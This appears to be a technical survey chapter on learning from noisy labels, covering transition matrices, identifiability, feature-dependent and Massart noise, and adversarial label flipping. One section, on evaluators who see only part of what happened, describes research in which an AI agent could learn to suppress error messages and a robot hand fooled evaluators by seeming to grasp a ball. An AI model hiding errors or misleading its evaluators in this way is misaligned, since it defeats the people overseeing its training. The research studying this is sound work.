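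Nobody observes $p(x)$, but suppose there is a list of scores $w$, one for each recorded label, such that $Tw = d$. Then

$$d \cdot p(x) = (Tw)\cdot p(x) = w \cdot \left(T^{\top}p(x)\right) = w \cdot \tilde p(x)$$

so the average score of the noisy labels equals the difference in loss. The vectors that one can write as $Tw$ form the column space of $T$. A decision is therefore learnable from noisy labels if the differences between its options' losses lie in this space.

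For the workers who can't tell cats from lynxes, the scores are −1.25 for a recorded cat or lynx and 1.25 for a recorded dog. The average score for the blurry photographs is −1.25 × 0.58 + 1.25 × 0.42 = −0.2, so "feline" is the better answer. Its error rate is 40%, compared with 60% for "dog", in both of the cases that we can't tell apart from the labels.

If the difference between the two options' losses lies outside the column space, some change in the clean posterior alters the expected loss difference without changing the distribution of noisy labels. When the two options are nearly tied, that change can reverse which one is better. The only exception is when one option is at least as good as the other for every class, because then the decision needs no labels.

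The two channels above both lose one dimension, but they lose opposite decisions:

| Decision | Difference in losses | Two equal rows | Dog row is the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feline or dog | (−1, −1, 1) | Learnable | Not learnable |
| Cat or lynx | (−1, 1, 0) | Not learnable | Learnable |

When the rows for cat and lynx are equal, every vector in the column space has the same entry for both. In the other channel, the entry for dog must be the average of the entries for cat and lynx. With that channel, a program can therefore separate cats from lynxes but not dogs from the rest, even though "dog" is the most common label for dogs.

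The same condition appears in partial monitoring, the study of learners who never see their own losses. In each round, the learner chooses an action and receives a signal that depends on the action and on a hidden outcome. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a spam filter that can deliver an email, put it in the spam folder, or ask the recipient whether it is spam. Asking incurs a fixed loss but is the only action that produces any information.

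Each action here works as a noise channel from outcomes to signals. A game is globally observable if every difference between two actions' losses lies in the combined column space of these channels, which is close to the definition in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015). In games that fail this condition, which researchers call hopeless, the learner's regret (its total excess loss compared with the best policy) grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits this result to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer. In observable games that require learning, the best achievable regret over $n$ rounds grows like $n^{1/2}$ or $n^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 or 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with a million for a hopeless game.

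A learner in partial monitoring can choose its channel, unlike someone with a finished dataset. Without the option to ask, the spam filter's game is hopeless. If the loss from asking is less than half the loss from an error, asking is the best action for doubtful emails, so the filter collects information while acting well and its regret grows at the slower rate. If the loss from asking is larger than that, asking is never the best action in itself. The filter then has to accept extra loss to get information it can use only later, and its regret grows like $n^{2/3}$.

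### What the corrections do with the missing information

Backward correction requires an inverse, which a rank-deficient matrix doesn't have. An obvious substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which returns the shortest vector compatible with the noisy posterior. For the blurry photographs, this vector is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which gives cat and lynx equal probability. The result need not be a probability distribution. On the channel where the dog row is the average of the other two, an image that is certainly a cat comes out as (0.83, −0.17, 0.33), and one that is certainly a dog comes out as one third of each class.

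Lin and Lin remark that it is unclear whether the corrected loss still has the right average if one uses a pseudo-inverse. In general it doesn't. With two equal rows, the losses for answering "cat" should be (0, 1, 1), but the corrected losses average (0.5, 0.5, 1). The answer "lynx" gets the same averages, so the corrected loss can't distinguish the two answers. For a learnable decision, however, the error in the average is the same for every option, so the corrected loss still ranks the options correctly.

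Forward correction always produces valid probabilities, but these can be misleading. The loss depends on the network's output $q(x)$ only through $T^{\top}q(x)$, so (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4) all fit the blurry photographs equally well. Which one training produces depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and the details of training. The network may therefore give "lynx" a much higher probability than the other feline with no basis in the labels. The felines' total of 0.6 is reliable, so a careful user would add the two probabilities and ignore the split. Training several networks from different starting weights may expose the problem if their outputs disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence that the split is correct, because similar networks can have the same arbitrary bias.

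### Detecting the problem and repairing it

Pairs of labels can reveal a deficient channel without any clean labels. Suppose that two workers label every photograph, that both follow the channel in which the dog row is the average, and that the classes are equally common. The pairs of labels then have these frequencies:

| First label | Second label: cat | Second label: lynx | Second label: dog |
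|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10.15% | 9.07% | 11.78% |
| Lynx | 9.07% | 10.15% | 11.78% |
| Dog | 11.78% | 11.78% | 14.44% |

The first two rows add up to 1.63 times the third, so only two of the rows are independent. In general, the table equals $T^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,T$, where $\pi$ contains the class shares. The table has the same rank (number of independent rows) as $T$ if every class occurs and the workers err independently.

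This test has two weaknesses. First, with 10,000 pairs, the sampling error of each entry is about 0.3 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish slightly independent rows from dependent ones. Second, the table shows how many dimensions are missing, but finding out which decisions they affect requires knowing $T$ itself. The workers who confuse cats and lynxes, for example, would also produce a table of rank two.

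If the rows of $T$ are dependent but distinct, repeated labels can recover information that single labels lose. A group of dogs and an even mix of cats and lynxes get single labels in the same proportions, but when two workers label each photograph, one answers "cat" and the other "lynx" for 19.2% of the dogs and 17.6% of the mixed group. The mixed group's figure is lower because two workers looking at the same cat both lean towards "cat". With $T$ known, two labels per photograph are enough in principle to recover the clean posterior. In practice, the difference is so small that it takes about 2,300 pairs from similar photographs to reach two standard errors.

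With $T$ unknown, Kruskal's condition requires five labels per photograph. The three rows lie on a line, so besides the line itself there are five unknowns: three positions on it and two class shares (the third follows from the others). Each label per photograph adds one equation in these unknowns. With $K$ classes, the same count gives $2K-1$. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that $2K-1$ repeated observations are always enough when the rows are distinct, and that $2K-2$ are sometimes too few.

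Many deficient channels need far fewer labels. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that if every set of $k$ rows is linearly independent, $(2K-1)/(k-1)$ labels are enough, and that no smaller number works in general. If one row out of ten is a mixture of all nine others and there is no other dependence, the formula gives 19/8, so three labels suffice, the same number as for an invertible channel. If only pairs of rows are guaranteed to be independent, the formula gives 19 labels.

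Repeated labels cannot separate classes with equal rows. Cats and lynxes produce the same distribution of answers whether one such worker labels them or a thousand do. Workers with a different weakness can help. Suppose a second group recognises cats but confuses lynxes with dogs. Neither group's matrix has an inverse, but every difference in losses lies in the combined column space of the two. If both matrices are known and photographs are assigned to the groups at random, each photograph needs labels from only one group. Yoshida and colleagues point out that several sources of labels can be treated as a single larger channel.

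Trusted labels also work, but only if the program trains on them, because using them to estimate $T$ would just confirm that two rows are equal. Since the noisy labels already separate felines from dogs, experts need to label only the felines. If the features show two clearly separate clusters of felines, one trusted label in each may be enough to name them.

An assumption about the features can replace extra labels when the rows are distinct. Lin and Lin consider data in which every example is an anchor point, one whose class is certain. The program can then estimate an example's noisy posterior and choose the class with the nearest row of $T$. They prove that the error rate is at most

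$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between two rows, measured as the sum of absolute differences, and $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated noisy posteriors, a standard measure of the gap between distributions. On the channel where the dog row is the average, $\gamma$ is 0.18, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires a $D$ of about 0.00001. If the assumed rows of $T$ are each off by 0.01 on the same scale, the bound rises by another 11 percentage points. The assumption of certainty also does a lot of work here, because without it a photograph that could equally well be a cat or a lynx comes out as "dog".

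### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems on human preferences. An evaluator compares two runs of the system, and a program infers a reward from many such comparisons. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the evaluator sees only part of each run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. Given that belief, the evaluator tends to prefer the run with the higher expected return (total reward).

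Let $G$ be the list of true returns, one for each possible run, and let each row of a matrix $B$ contain the evaluator's beliefs after one possible observation. The comparisons then depend only on $BG$. Any change to $G$ that $B$ maps to zero leaves them unaffected, and such changes form the kernel of $B$. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback determines $G$ only up to a constant and an element of

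$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ is the set of returns that one can build by adding up rewards for individual states. They call this set the ambiguity. It corresponds to the changes in a clean posterior that a deficient $T$ hides.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed them. The evaluator's comparisons therefore determine only an average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each case is. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that messages were suppressed in a successful installation. Rewards of 6 for both kinds of success would then produce the same feedback as rewards of 5 for an ordinary success and 15 for one with suppressed messages. A system trained on the second pair would learn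 to hide errors, even though the training program had modelled the evaluator correctly.

In another example, the agent chooses how much detail to log, and the feedback does determine the return. The kernel of $B$ isn't zero, so some changes to the return would leave the feedback the same, but none of those changes could come from adding up rewards for individual states.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Training that ignored the evaluator's limited view did not find the best behaviour in any of them. Training that used the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth setting and in one of the three where training succeeded, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the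 limited view.

The positive results assume that the program is given the evaluator's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in $B$ leads to only a small error in the inferred return. As with noisy labels, this guarantee weakens when $B$ is close to making the return ambiguous. The researchers also acknowledge that specifying beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic.

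*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features of a run. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators approved of a robot hand because it seemed on video to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program with a model of this belief could attribute the approval to grasping instead of to the misleading position.

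The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every run are linear combinations of the features that evaluators believe they see across all observations. This resembles the column-space condition for labels. For example, if nothing in the logs ever makes evaluators suspect a data leak, we can't learn from their feedback how much they would mind one.

Lang and Forré also relax the need for exact beliefs. The program may use a broader set of features, provided that some linear translation turns them into the evaluator's features and is consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest taking such features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this. A broader set is more likely to include what evaluators care about, but it adds unknowns, so the same feedback may leave more of them undetermined.

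Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a training program that can't observe some states, such as a user's intentions, and has to infer them with an imperfect model. More comparisons shrink one part of their bound on the error in the reward, but not the part that depends on the model's accuracy.

Repeated questions can help with preferences as they do with labels. If half of all answers favour response A over response B, everyone may be undecided, or half the annotators may firmly prefer A and the other half B. One anonymous answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each annotator twice can if the two answers are independent given that person's view, because undecided people will contradict themselves half the time and firm ones never will. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves exactly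 what information such repeats, and an option to abstain, add to single answers.

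## What if the error rate differs from example to example?

A single transition matrix can lead to wrong decisions even if it is exactly right on average. If a blurry scan is malignant with probability 0.6, and annotators miss 30% of malignant blurry scans but never call a benign one malignant, the noisy posterior for "positive" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The recorded label is therefore more likely to be "negative", although "positive" is the better diagnosis.

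Suppose the other half of the dataset consists of sharp scans, which annotators always label correctly. If malignant scans are equally common in both halves, the average matrix has 15% of positives labeled negative, and the corrected threshold is 0.425, which the blurry scan still narrowly misses. A sharp scan with a clean posterior of 0.45, which needed no correction, now counts as positive. If clean posteriors were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both halves, these mistakes would raise the error rate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points without correction.

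Averaging the error rates can also hide the need for a correction. If annotators miss 30% of the positives in one half of the scans and mark 30% of the negatives as positive in the other, the average matrix has a 15% error rate in each direction. That leaves the threshold at 0.5, but the right thresholds are 0.35 for the first half and 0.65 for the second.

### How human errors vary

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues studied real mistakes by paying Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image, earning three cents per ten images, with bonuses for prolific workers. The researchers never used the true labels to reject work and blocked only people whose answers followed a fixed pattern. For CIFAR-100N, one worker per image chose one of 20 broad categories,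 then a class within that category.

A single worker's CIFAR-10N labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote of three workers is wrong 9% of the time. The dataset also has a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of the class labels and 25.6% of the broad category labels are wrong. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man".

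If each worker had erred on a random 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, at least one of the three would have erred on about 44% of them. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that mistakes cluster on certain images. Unequal error rates between classes could also explain this, so showing that errors depend on features requires comparing images within a class.

Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true class into five clusters with similar features and found that the workers' error rates clearly differed between clusters. When they simulated labels using each class's average error rates, the clusters within a class looked alike. A statistical test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test counted ten altered versions of the same images and labels as separate observations, but the differences are also plain in the raw frequencies.

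The simulated labels also show how much of the damage a matrix can account for. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels, in percent, for the same network trained on human labels and on labels simulated from the corresponding average matrix:

| Training labels | Share wrong | No correction: human | No correction: simulated | Forward correction: human | Forward correction: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
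| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

With clean labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst set of human labels lowered this by 15 points. Simulated labels with the same class-to-class error rates lowered it by only about 6, so the other 9 points depend on which images have wrong labels. Forward correction recovered only two of the 15 points. On CIFAR-100, human and simulated labels lowered accuracy about equally, so feature dependence doesn't always matter this much.

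### Estimating rates for groups and parts

One label per example isn't enough to determine the error rates $T(x)$. Three independent labels would be, but few datasets have them. Every method for estimating varying rates therefore assumes that some examples share the same rates.

The simplest assumption is that the data falls into a few known groups, each with its own matrix. Diochnos describes a two-class version called constant-partition noise. The earlier estimators then work within each group, provided their assumptions hold there. Groups of difficult examples tend to have high error rates and no clear-cut cases, so the anchor-point method is least reliable for the groups that most need correction.

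Smaller groups are more uniform but contain fewer examples. In the extreme case, a group consists of an example and its two nearest neighbours, and the neighbours' labels are treated as repeated labels of that example. Liu and colleagues point out that this only works if the neighbours share the example's error rates as well as its true class. Part-dependent models instead combine matrices for different parts of an image. This approach assumes that a part affects annotators in the same way wherever it occurs.

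Features can also serve as the missing labels. Kruskal's theorem applies to any observations that are independent given the true class, so ear shape and tail length could replace two of three annotators if all the animals in a group share one matrix. But if long-eared cats also tend to have long tails, the two features aren't independent given the class, and the estimates will be wrong.

Methods that use trusted labels require weaker assumptions. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* describes one for two classes. It learns how the error rates vary with the features from a small set of expert-checked examples, and learns the noisy posterior from the large noisy set. Each example's threshold comes from putting its own error rates into the earlier formula, which gives 0.35 for the blurry scans. Because the estimated rates are imprecise, the method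 relabels only examples whose noisy posterior is far from the threshold. It sends some of the others to experts or gives them provisional labels that vary during training. The expert-checked set must still cover every kind of example in the noisy set, with the same error rates.

### When it is best to ignore the noise

If there is no way to estimate the rates, the remaining option is to train as if the labels were clean. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that this is close to the best possible strategy for someone who knows nothing else about the noise. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about an example by its relative signal strength. For two classes, with $p$ and $\tilde p$ the clean and noisy chances of a positive, this is

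$$M(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12}{p(x)-\tfrac12},\; 0\right\}$$

A blurry scan with a clean posterior of 0.9 has a noisy posterior of 0.63 and a strength of 0.13/0.4, or about 0.33. The scan with a clean posterior of 0.6 has a strength of 0 because its noisy labels favour the wrong answer.

With more classes, one compares the lead of the most probable class over each other class $j$ before and after the noise, and takes the smallest ratio:

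$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde p_i(x) - \tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)}$$

A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite. If an example certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), its strength is 0.3.

Suppose that the strength exceeds some level $\kappa$ for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of examples. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, there is a problem of this kind with $K$ classes on which its expected excess error is at least

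$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $c$. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. A noisy posterior of 0.42 could come from the blurry scan above or from a scan with a clean posterior of 0.42 and no noise, and the two call for opposite decisions. In the worst case, the weak examples are clear-cut and their labels contain no hint of the right class, so a random guess is wrong a share $(K-1)/K$ of the time.

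The candidate classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels has an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{V/n}/\kappa$, ignoring logarithms, where $V$ measures how flexible the candidates are. This bound requires the best classifier for the noisy labels to be among the candidates. With two classes and a weak region of 4%, the unavoidable part of the excess error is 2% for any method, and ignoring the noise at most doubles that part to 4%.

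Correction can still help, because the lower bound applies to a learner who doesn't know which way the noise pushes. Someone who knows the medical channel can correct the decisions on all the zero-strength examples by moving the threshold.

Some label noise needs no correction. If every example's true class is certain, the best classifier for noisy labels is also the best for clean ones exactly when the correct label is the most likely one for every example. Error rates can otherwise vary freely, and with ten classes almost 90% of the labels could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that when true classes can be uncertain, only noise that spreads each example's errors evenly over the wrong classes leaves the best decision unchanged for every possible clean posterior. The total error rate can still differ between examples.

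### Tests with fixed features

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They kept its features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on Wei and colleagues' noisy labels. It scored 98.7% with the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N and 83.2% with CIFAR-100N, compared with 97.7% and 73.8% for the best specialised method on the public leaderboard. A specialised method did better only on the worst set, where it scored 96.3% against 95.7%.

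The comparison reflects pretraining as much as noise, because the specialised methods didn't start from DINOv2's features. But it fits the theory, because the researchers estimate that the most likely noisy label is wrong for at most 4% of images, even in the worst set, where 40% of labels are wrong.

Later experiments show that ignoring the noise can be unsafe even with fixed features. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from networks pretrained on ImageNet. With 40% uniform noise and default settings, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 64.0% for one network and from 88.8% to 49.0% for another. These classifiers have 5,120 and 12,800 weights, both more than the number of training images, so the term with $V/n$ in the bound is large. Using 1,000 clean validation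 images to tune the penalty on large weights brought accuracy back to 78.6% and 85.9%. One can therefore still ignore the noise in the training labels if the classifier is kept from fitting it.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, used DINOv2 features to classify photographs of skin lesions. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged over the eight classes. With 40% uniform noise, a linear classifier scored 40.9%, a small network 45.4%, and a method that holds the network to its early predictions 55.6%. When the wrong labels came from similar-looking classes, that method lost its advantage. The best method there trained on examples whose labels matched a simpler classifier's predictions and scored 56.7%, against 53.6% for the small network.

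Class sizes explain part of the difference from CIFAR. The dataset has 12,875 ordinary moles and 239 dermatofibromas, a rare benign growth. At 40% uniform noise, about 143 dermatofibromas keep their label, while about 736 moles are mislabeled as dermatofibromas. Uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers by ordinary accuracy, but ordinary accuracy gives little weight to a class this rare.

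### Massart noise: enough signal, but a hard search

Under Massart noise, every flip rate $\eta(x)$ is at most $\eta$, a bound below one half. The standard model also assumes that a fixed rule determines every clean label. The correct label is therefore always more likely than the wrong one, so the noise doesn't change the best classifier. Zhu and colleagues' signal strength is $1-2\eta(x)$, which is at least $1-2\eta$. The blurry scan with a clean posterior of 0.6 doesn't fit this model, because its true class is uncertain. The next section covers adversaries that aren't held to a bound below one half.

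With unlimited computing time, Massart noise is therefore only a little worse than clean data. Tsybakov noise, which has no such bound, requires more examples. Its parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when nearly random labels are rarer. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) settled a question that had been open for decades by proving that the number of examples needed for an excess error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^{2-\alpha}$. Halving the excess error takes between two and four times as many examples.

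Finding a good classifier efficiently is much harder, even for linear classifiers. Efficient algorithms for uniform flips rely on the noise reducing every label's average influence by the same factor, $1-2\eta$, which is 0.2 at a flip rate of 40%. If the adversary leaves half of the labels clean, those labels have five times as much influence as the others. An algorithm designed for uniform noise may then fit the clean labels at the expense of the rest, so its result can be worse even though there is less noise.

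For decades, nobody had an efficient algorithm with any useful guarantee for this problem. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found one in 2019. Its classifier disagrees with at most a share $\eta+\epsilon$ of the noisy labels, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes. The true rule disagrees with them less often, at the average flip rate, which papers call opt. Any classifier $h$ has the disagreement rate

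$$\text{opt} + \mathbb{E}\left[(1-2\eta(x))\,\mathbf 1[h \text{ is wrong on } x]\right]$$

With uniform flips, opt equals $\eta$, so a disagreement rate of $\eta+\epsilon$ means a clean error of only $\epsilon/(1-2\eta)$. But suppose 10% of examples have a flip rate of 40% and the rest have none. Then opt is 4%, but the bound is still 40%. Being wrong on all the noisy examples raises a classifier's disagreement rate from 4% to 6%, so it could also be wrong on another 34% of the data and still meet the bound. Its clean error would then be 44%, which a guarantee close to opt would rule out.

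Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, cite strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can get an error rate below $\eta$ in general. Much of this evidence applies to algorithms that use the data only through averages, the same restriction that rules out learning parity functions, so it doesn't rule out every method.

### Fewer examples for linear classifiers

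Research has since concentrated on reaching $\eta+\epsilon$ with less data. It usually assumes a margin $\gamma$, meaning that no example lies closer than $\gamma$ to the true boundary when the features are scaled to length at most 1. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its last column is useful only for comparisons.

| Method | Noise | Examples needed | At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 |
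|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | None | 1/(γ²ε) | 10 thousand |
| Best method with unlimited time, reaches opt + ε | Massart, η = 0.4 | 1/((1−2η)γ²ε) | 50 thousand |
| Efficient, 2019 | Massart | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| Efficient, 2020 | Massart | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Efficient, 2025 | Massart | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |
| Efficient, 2023 | Uniform flips | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |

Two teams found the 2025 bound independently. The algorithm in Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, is short enough to give in full. It starts with a weight vector $w = 0$ and processes one example at a time, with labels $\tilde y$ of +1 or −1 and a small step size $\lambda$:

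$$w \leftarrow w + \lambda\,\left(\tilde y - (1-2\eta)\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)\right)\frac{x}{|w\cdot x|+\gamma}$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, each label pushes the classifier towards itself, with strength 1.2 if the two disagree and 0.8 if they agree. If the classifier gets an example right and the label's flip rate is the maximum 40%, the average push is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, so the noise does no harm on average. If the label is never flipped, the push is 0.8 towards the truth. For an example that the classifier gets wrong, the average push towards the truth is between 0.4 and 1.2. The adversary can therefore slow the program down but can't make the average push point away from the true rule.

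The fraction on the right gives more weight to examples near the current boundary. Without it, distant examples would dominate and the program would no longer approximate counting mistakes. The 2020 algorithm avoided this by using only examples in a narrow band, which discarded most of the data. Adding $\gamma$ to the denominator prevents examples almost on the boundary from producing huge steps.

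Diakonikolas and Zarifis use a similar reweighting and prove a faster running time. They also cite evidence that efficient algorithms need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples even with uniform flips, so the dependence on $\epsilon$ probably can't be improved much. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend their method to the case where the bound on the error rate falls with distance from the boundary, which is closer to how people make mistakes. The number of examples then grows as $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon^4)$.

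### Checking the assumptions

An efficient algorithm can get close to opt if the noise is Massart and the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell curves), but the guarantee fails if either assumption is false. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that either returns a classifier or rejects the data. Whether or not the assumptions hold, any classifier it returns very probably has a disagreement rate within $\epsilon$ of the lowest that any linear classifier could achieve. If the assumptions do hold, the algorithm rarely rejects the data.

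The program first finds a candidate classifier and cuts the feature space into thin slices parallel to its boundary. It checks that the amount of data in each slice, and the data's average and spread, are close to what a Gaussian would produce. Under Massart noise, the labels in every region should agree with the true rule more often than they disagree, by a margin of at least $1-2\eta$. If the labels in some part of a slice fall short of this margin, either a better classifier exists or an assumption is false.

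For boundaries through the centre of the distribution, a 2025 algorithm does this in polynomial time when $\eta$ is fixed. For other boundaries, the 2026 result requires a number of examples equal to the number of features raised to a power that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. The value of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ is about 1.6 when the bound $\eta$ is 10% and 25 when it is 40%. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that both kinds of growth are unavoidable, so this is far from a practical test for very noisy labels.

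Like agreement between workers, the test can't confirm that most labels are right. If annotators reversed 80% of all labels, the data would fit the opposite rule with 20% noise, so the program could accept it and return a classifier that is wrong almost everywhere.

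## What can be learned when an adversary chooses which labels to flip?

If an adversary may flip a small share of the labels, a learner can still find a rule with an error of about that size, but more data won't reduce the error much further. Correcting for error rates doesn't help, because no transition matrix $T$, even one that varies with the features, describes the adversary's choices. Unlike under Massart noise, the adversary picks the labels to flip one by one, and its choice for one scan can depend on every other scan in the dataset.

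### Two rules that fit equally well

Suppose the adversary may flip a share $e$ of the labels, and two candidate rules, A and B, disagree on a share $2e$ of the examples. With 1,000 scans and $e$ = 5%, the rules disagree on 100 scans. If A is correct, the adversary can flip the labels of 50 of these scans at random, so that half of the 100 labels match A and half match B. If B is correct, the adversary can do the same, with the same result. The learner therefore can't tell from the data which rule is correct.

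Whatever classifier $h$ it returns, each disputed scan counts as an error either if A is correct or if B is. The two error rates therefore satisfy

$$\text{err}_A(h) + \text{err}_B(h) \geq 2e$$

so at least one of them is $e$ or more. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the number of labels the adversary may flip grows with it.

The limit is twice as high for a deterministic classifier if the disputed scans all have the same features, because it must give them all the same answer, which is wrong for all 100 in one of the two cases. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites $2e$ as the lowest error that deterministic rules can guarantee. Tossing a coin for each disputed scan would reduce the expected error to $e$.

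With enough data and computing time, a learner can reach an error rate of at most $2e$ by choosing the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If the true rule is among the candidates, it disagrees with at most a share $e$ of the labels, and the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that. The two rules therefore differ on at most $2e$ of the examples. At $e$ = 25%, this guarantees only an error rate of at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) therefore uses trusted labels when most of the crowd is adversarial, an approach the next section covers.

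### When the inputs may be false too

In Kearns and Li's malicious noise model, from the first section, an adversary may replace both the input and the label of a random share $e$ of the examples. In general, no learner can then guarantee an error rate below $e/(1-e)$. The table compares this adversary with others at $e$ = 5%, assuming a deterministic classifier, unlimited data and computing time, and a candidate rule that is perfect on clean data.

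| Examples the adversary can alter | What it can alter | Lowest error a learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | Labels | Near 0 |
| A random 5% | Inputs and labels | 5.3% |
| Any 5% it chooses | Labels | 10% |
| Any 5% it chooses | Inputs and labels | 10% |

An adversary who chooses which examples to flip does more damage than one who forges inputs, because each flip in the disputed group removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. A forged example also adds a wrong label, but it usually replaces a harmless example outside that group.

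The adversary in the last row produces what theorists call nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues showed how to convert any efficient algorithm that withstands malicious noise under every input distribution into an efficient one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by roughly $e$.

If an algorithm only has to work for one known distribution of inputs, it may tolerate more corruption from an adversary limited to random examples than from one that chooses which examples to corrupt. The two tolerable rates can differ by any factor, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. An adversary limited to random examples can leave the same input in the data with both labels. At least one of the two examples must then be false, and an algorithm can use this to learn what the adversary is doing. Algorithms that ignore these contradictory pairs lose this advantage, and their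 tolerable rates differ by at most a factor of about two.

### Limiting the influence of a single point

Statisticians had methods for arbitrary errors in numerical data long before computer scientists studied adversarial labels. Researchers in robust statistics look for estimates with bounded influence, which means that changing one data point, however drastically, can move the estimate only by a limited amount. They also look for a high breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted data at which an estimate is still guaranteed to stay near the truth.

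Suppose eight responses are 2 and two corrupted ones are 50. The mean is 11.6 and the median is 2. If the corrupted responses were 5,000 instead, the mean would be 1,001.6 and the median would still be 2. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single response can move it any distance, while the median has a breakdown point of one half.

The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, and the median minimises the sum of absolute errors. The Huber loss is a compromise. In the version that d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, use, the loss for an error $t$ is

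$$\Phi(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 t^2 & \text{if } |t| \leq 2 \\ 2|t| - 2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each response pulls on the estimate with a force equal to the slope of its loss, which never exceeds 2. In the example, the eight correct responses pull with a total force of $8(m-2)$, and the two corrupted ones pull the other way with $2 \times 2$. These forces are equal when the estimate $m$ is 2.5. The estimate would be the same if each corrupted response were 5,000.

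In regression, the program fits a line to the responses instead of a single number, and limiting the slope of the loss is no longer enough. Suppose the true rule is $y = x$. Nine examples have $x = 1$ and the correct response of 1, and one has $x = 10$ and a response the adversary changed from 10 to 0. For a line through the origin, the Huber loss gives a slope of 0.08 and the absolute loss gives a slope of 0, although the true slope is 1. Both losses limit the effect of a large error, but the effect on the line's slope is also multiplied by $x$, which is 10 for the changed example.

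### Trimming, step by step

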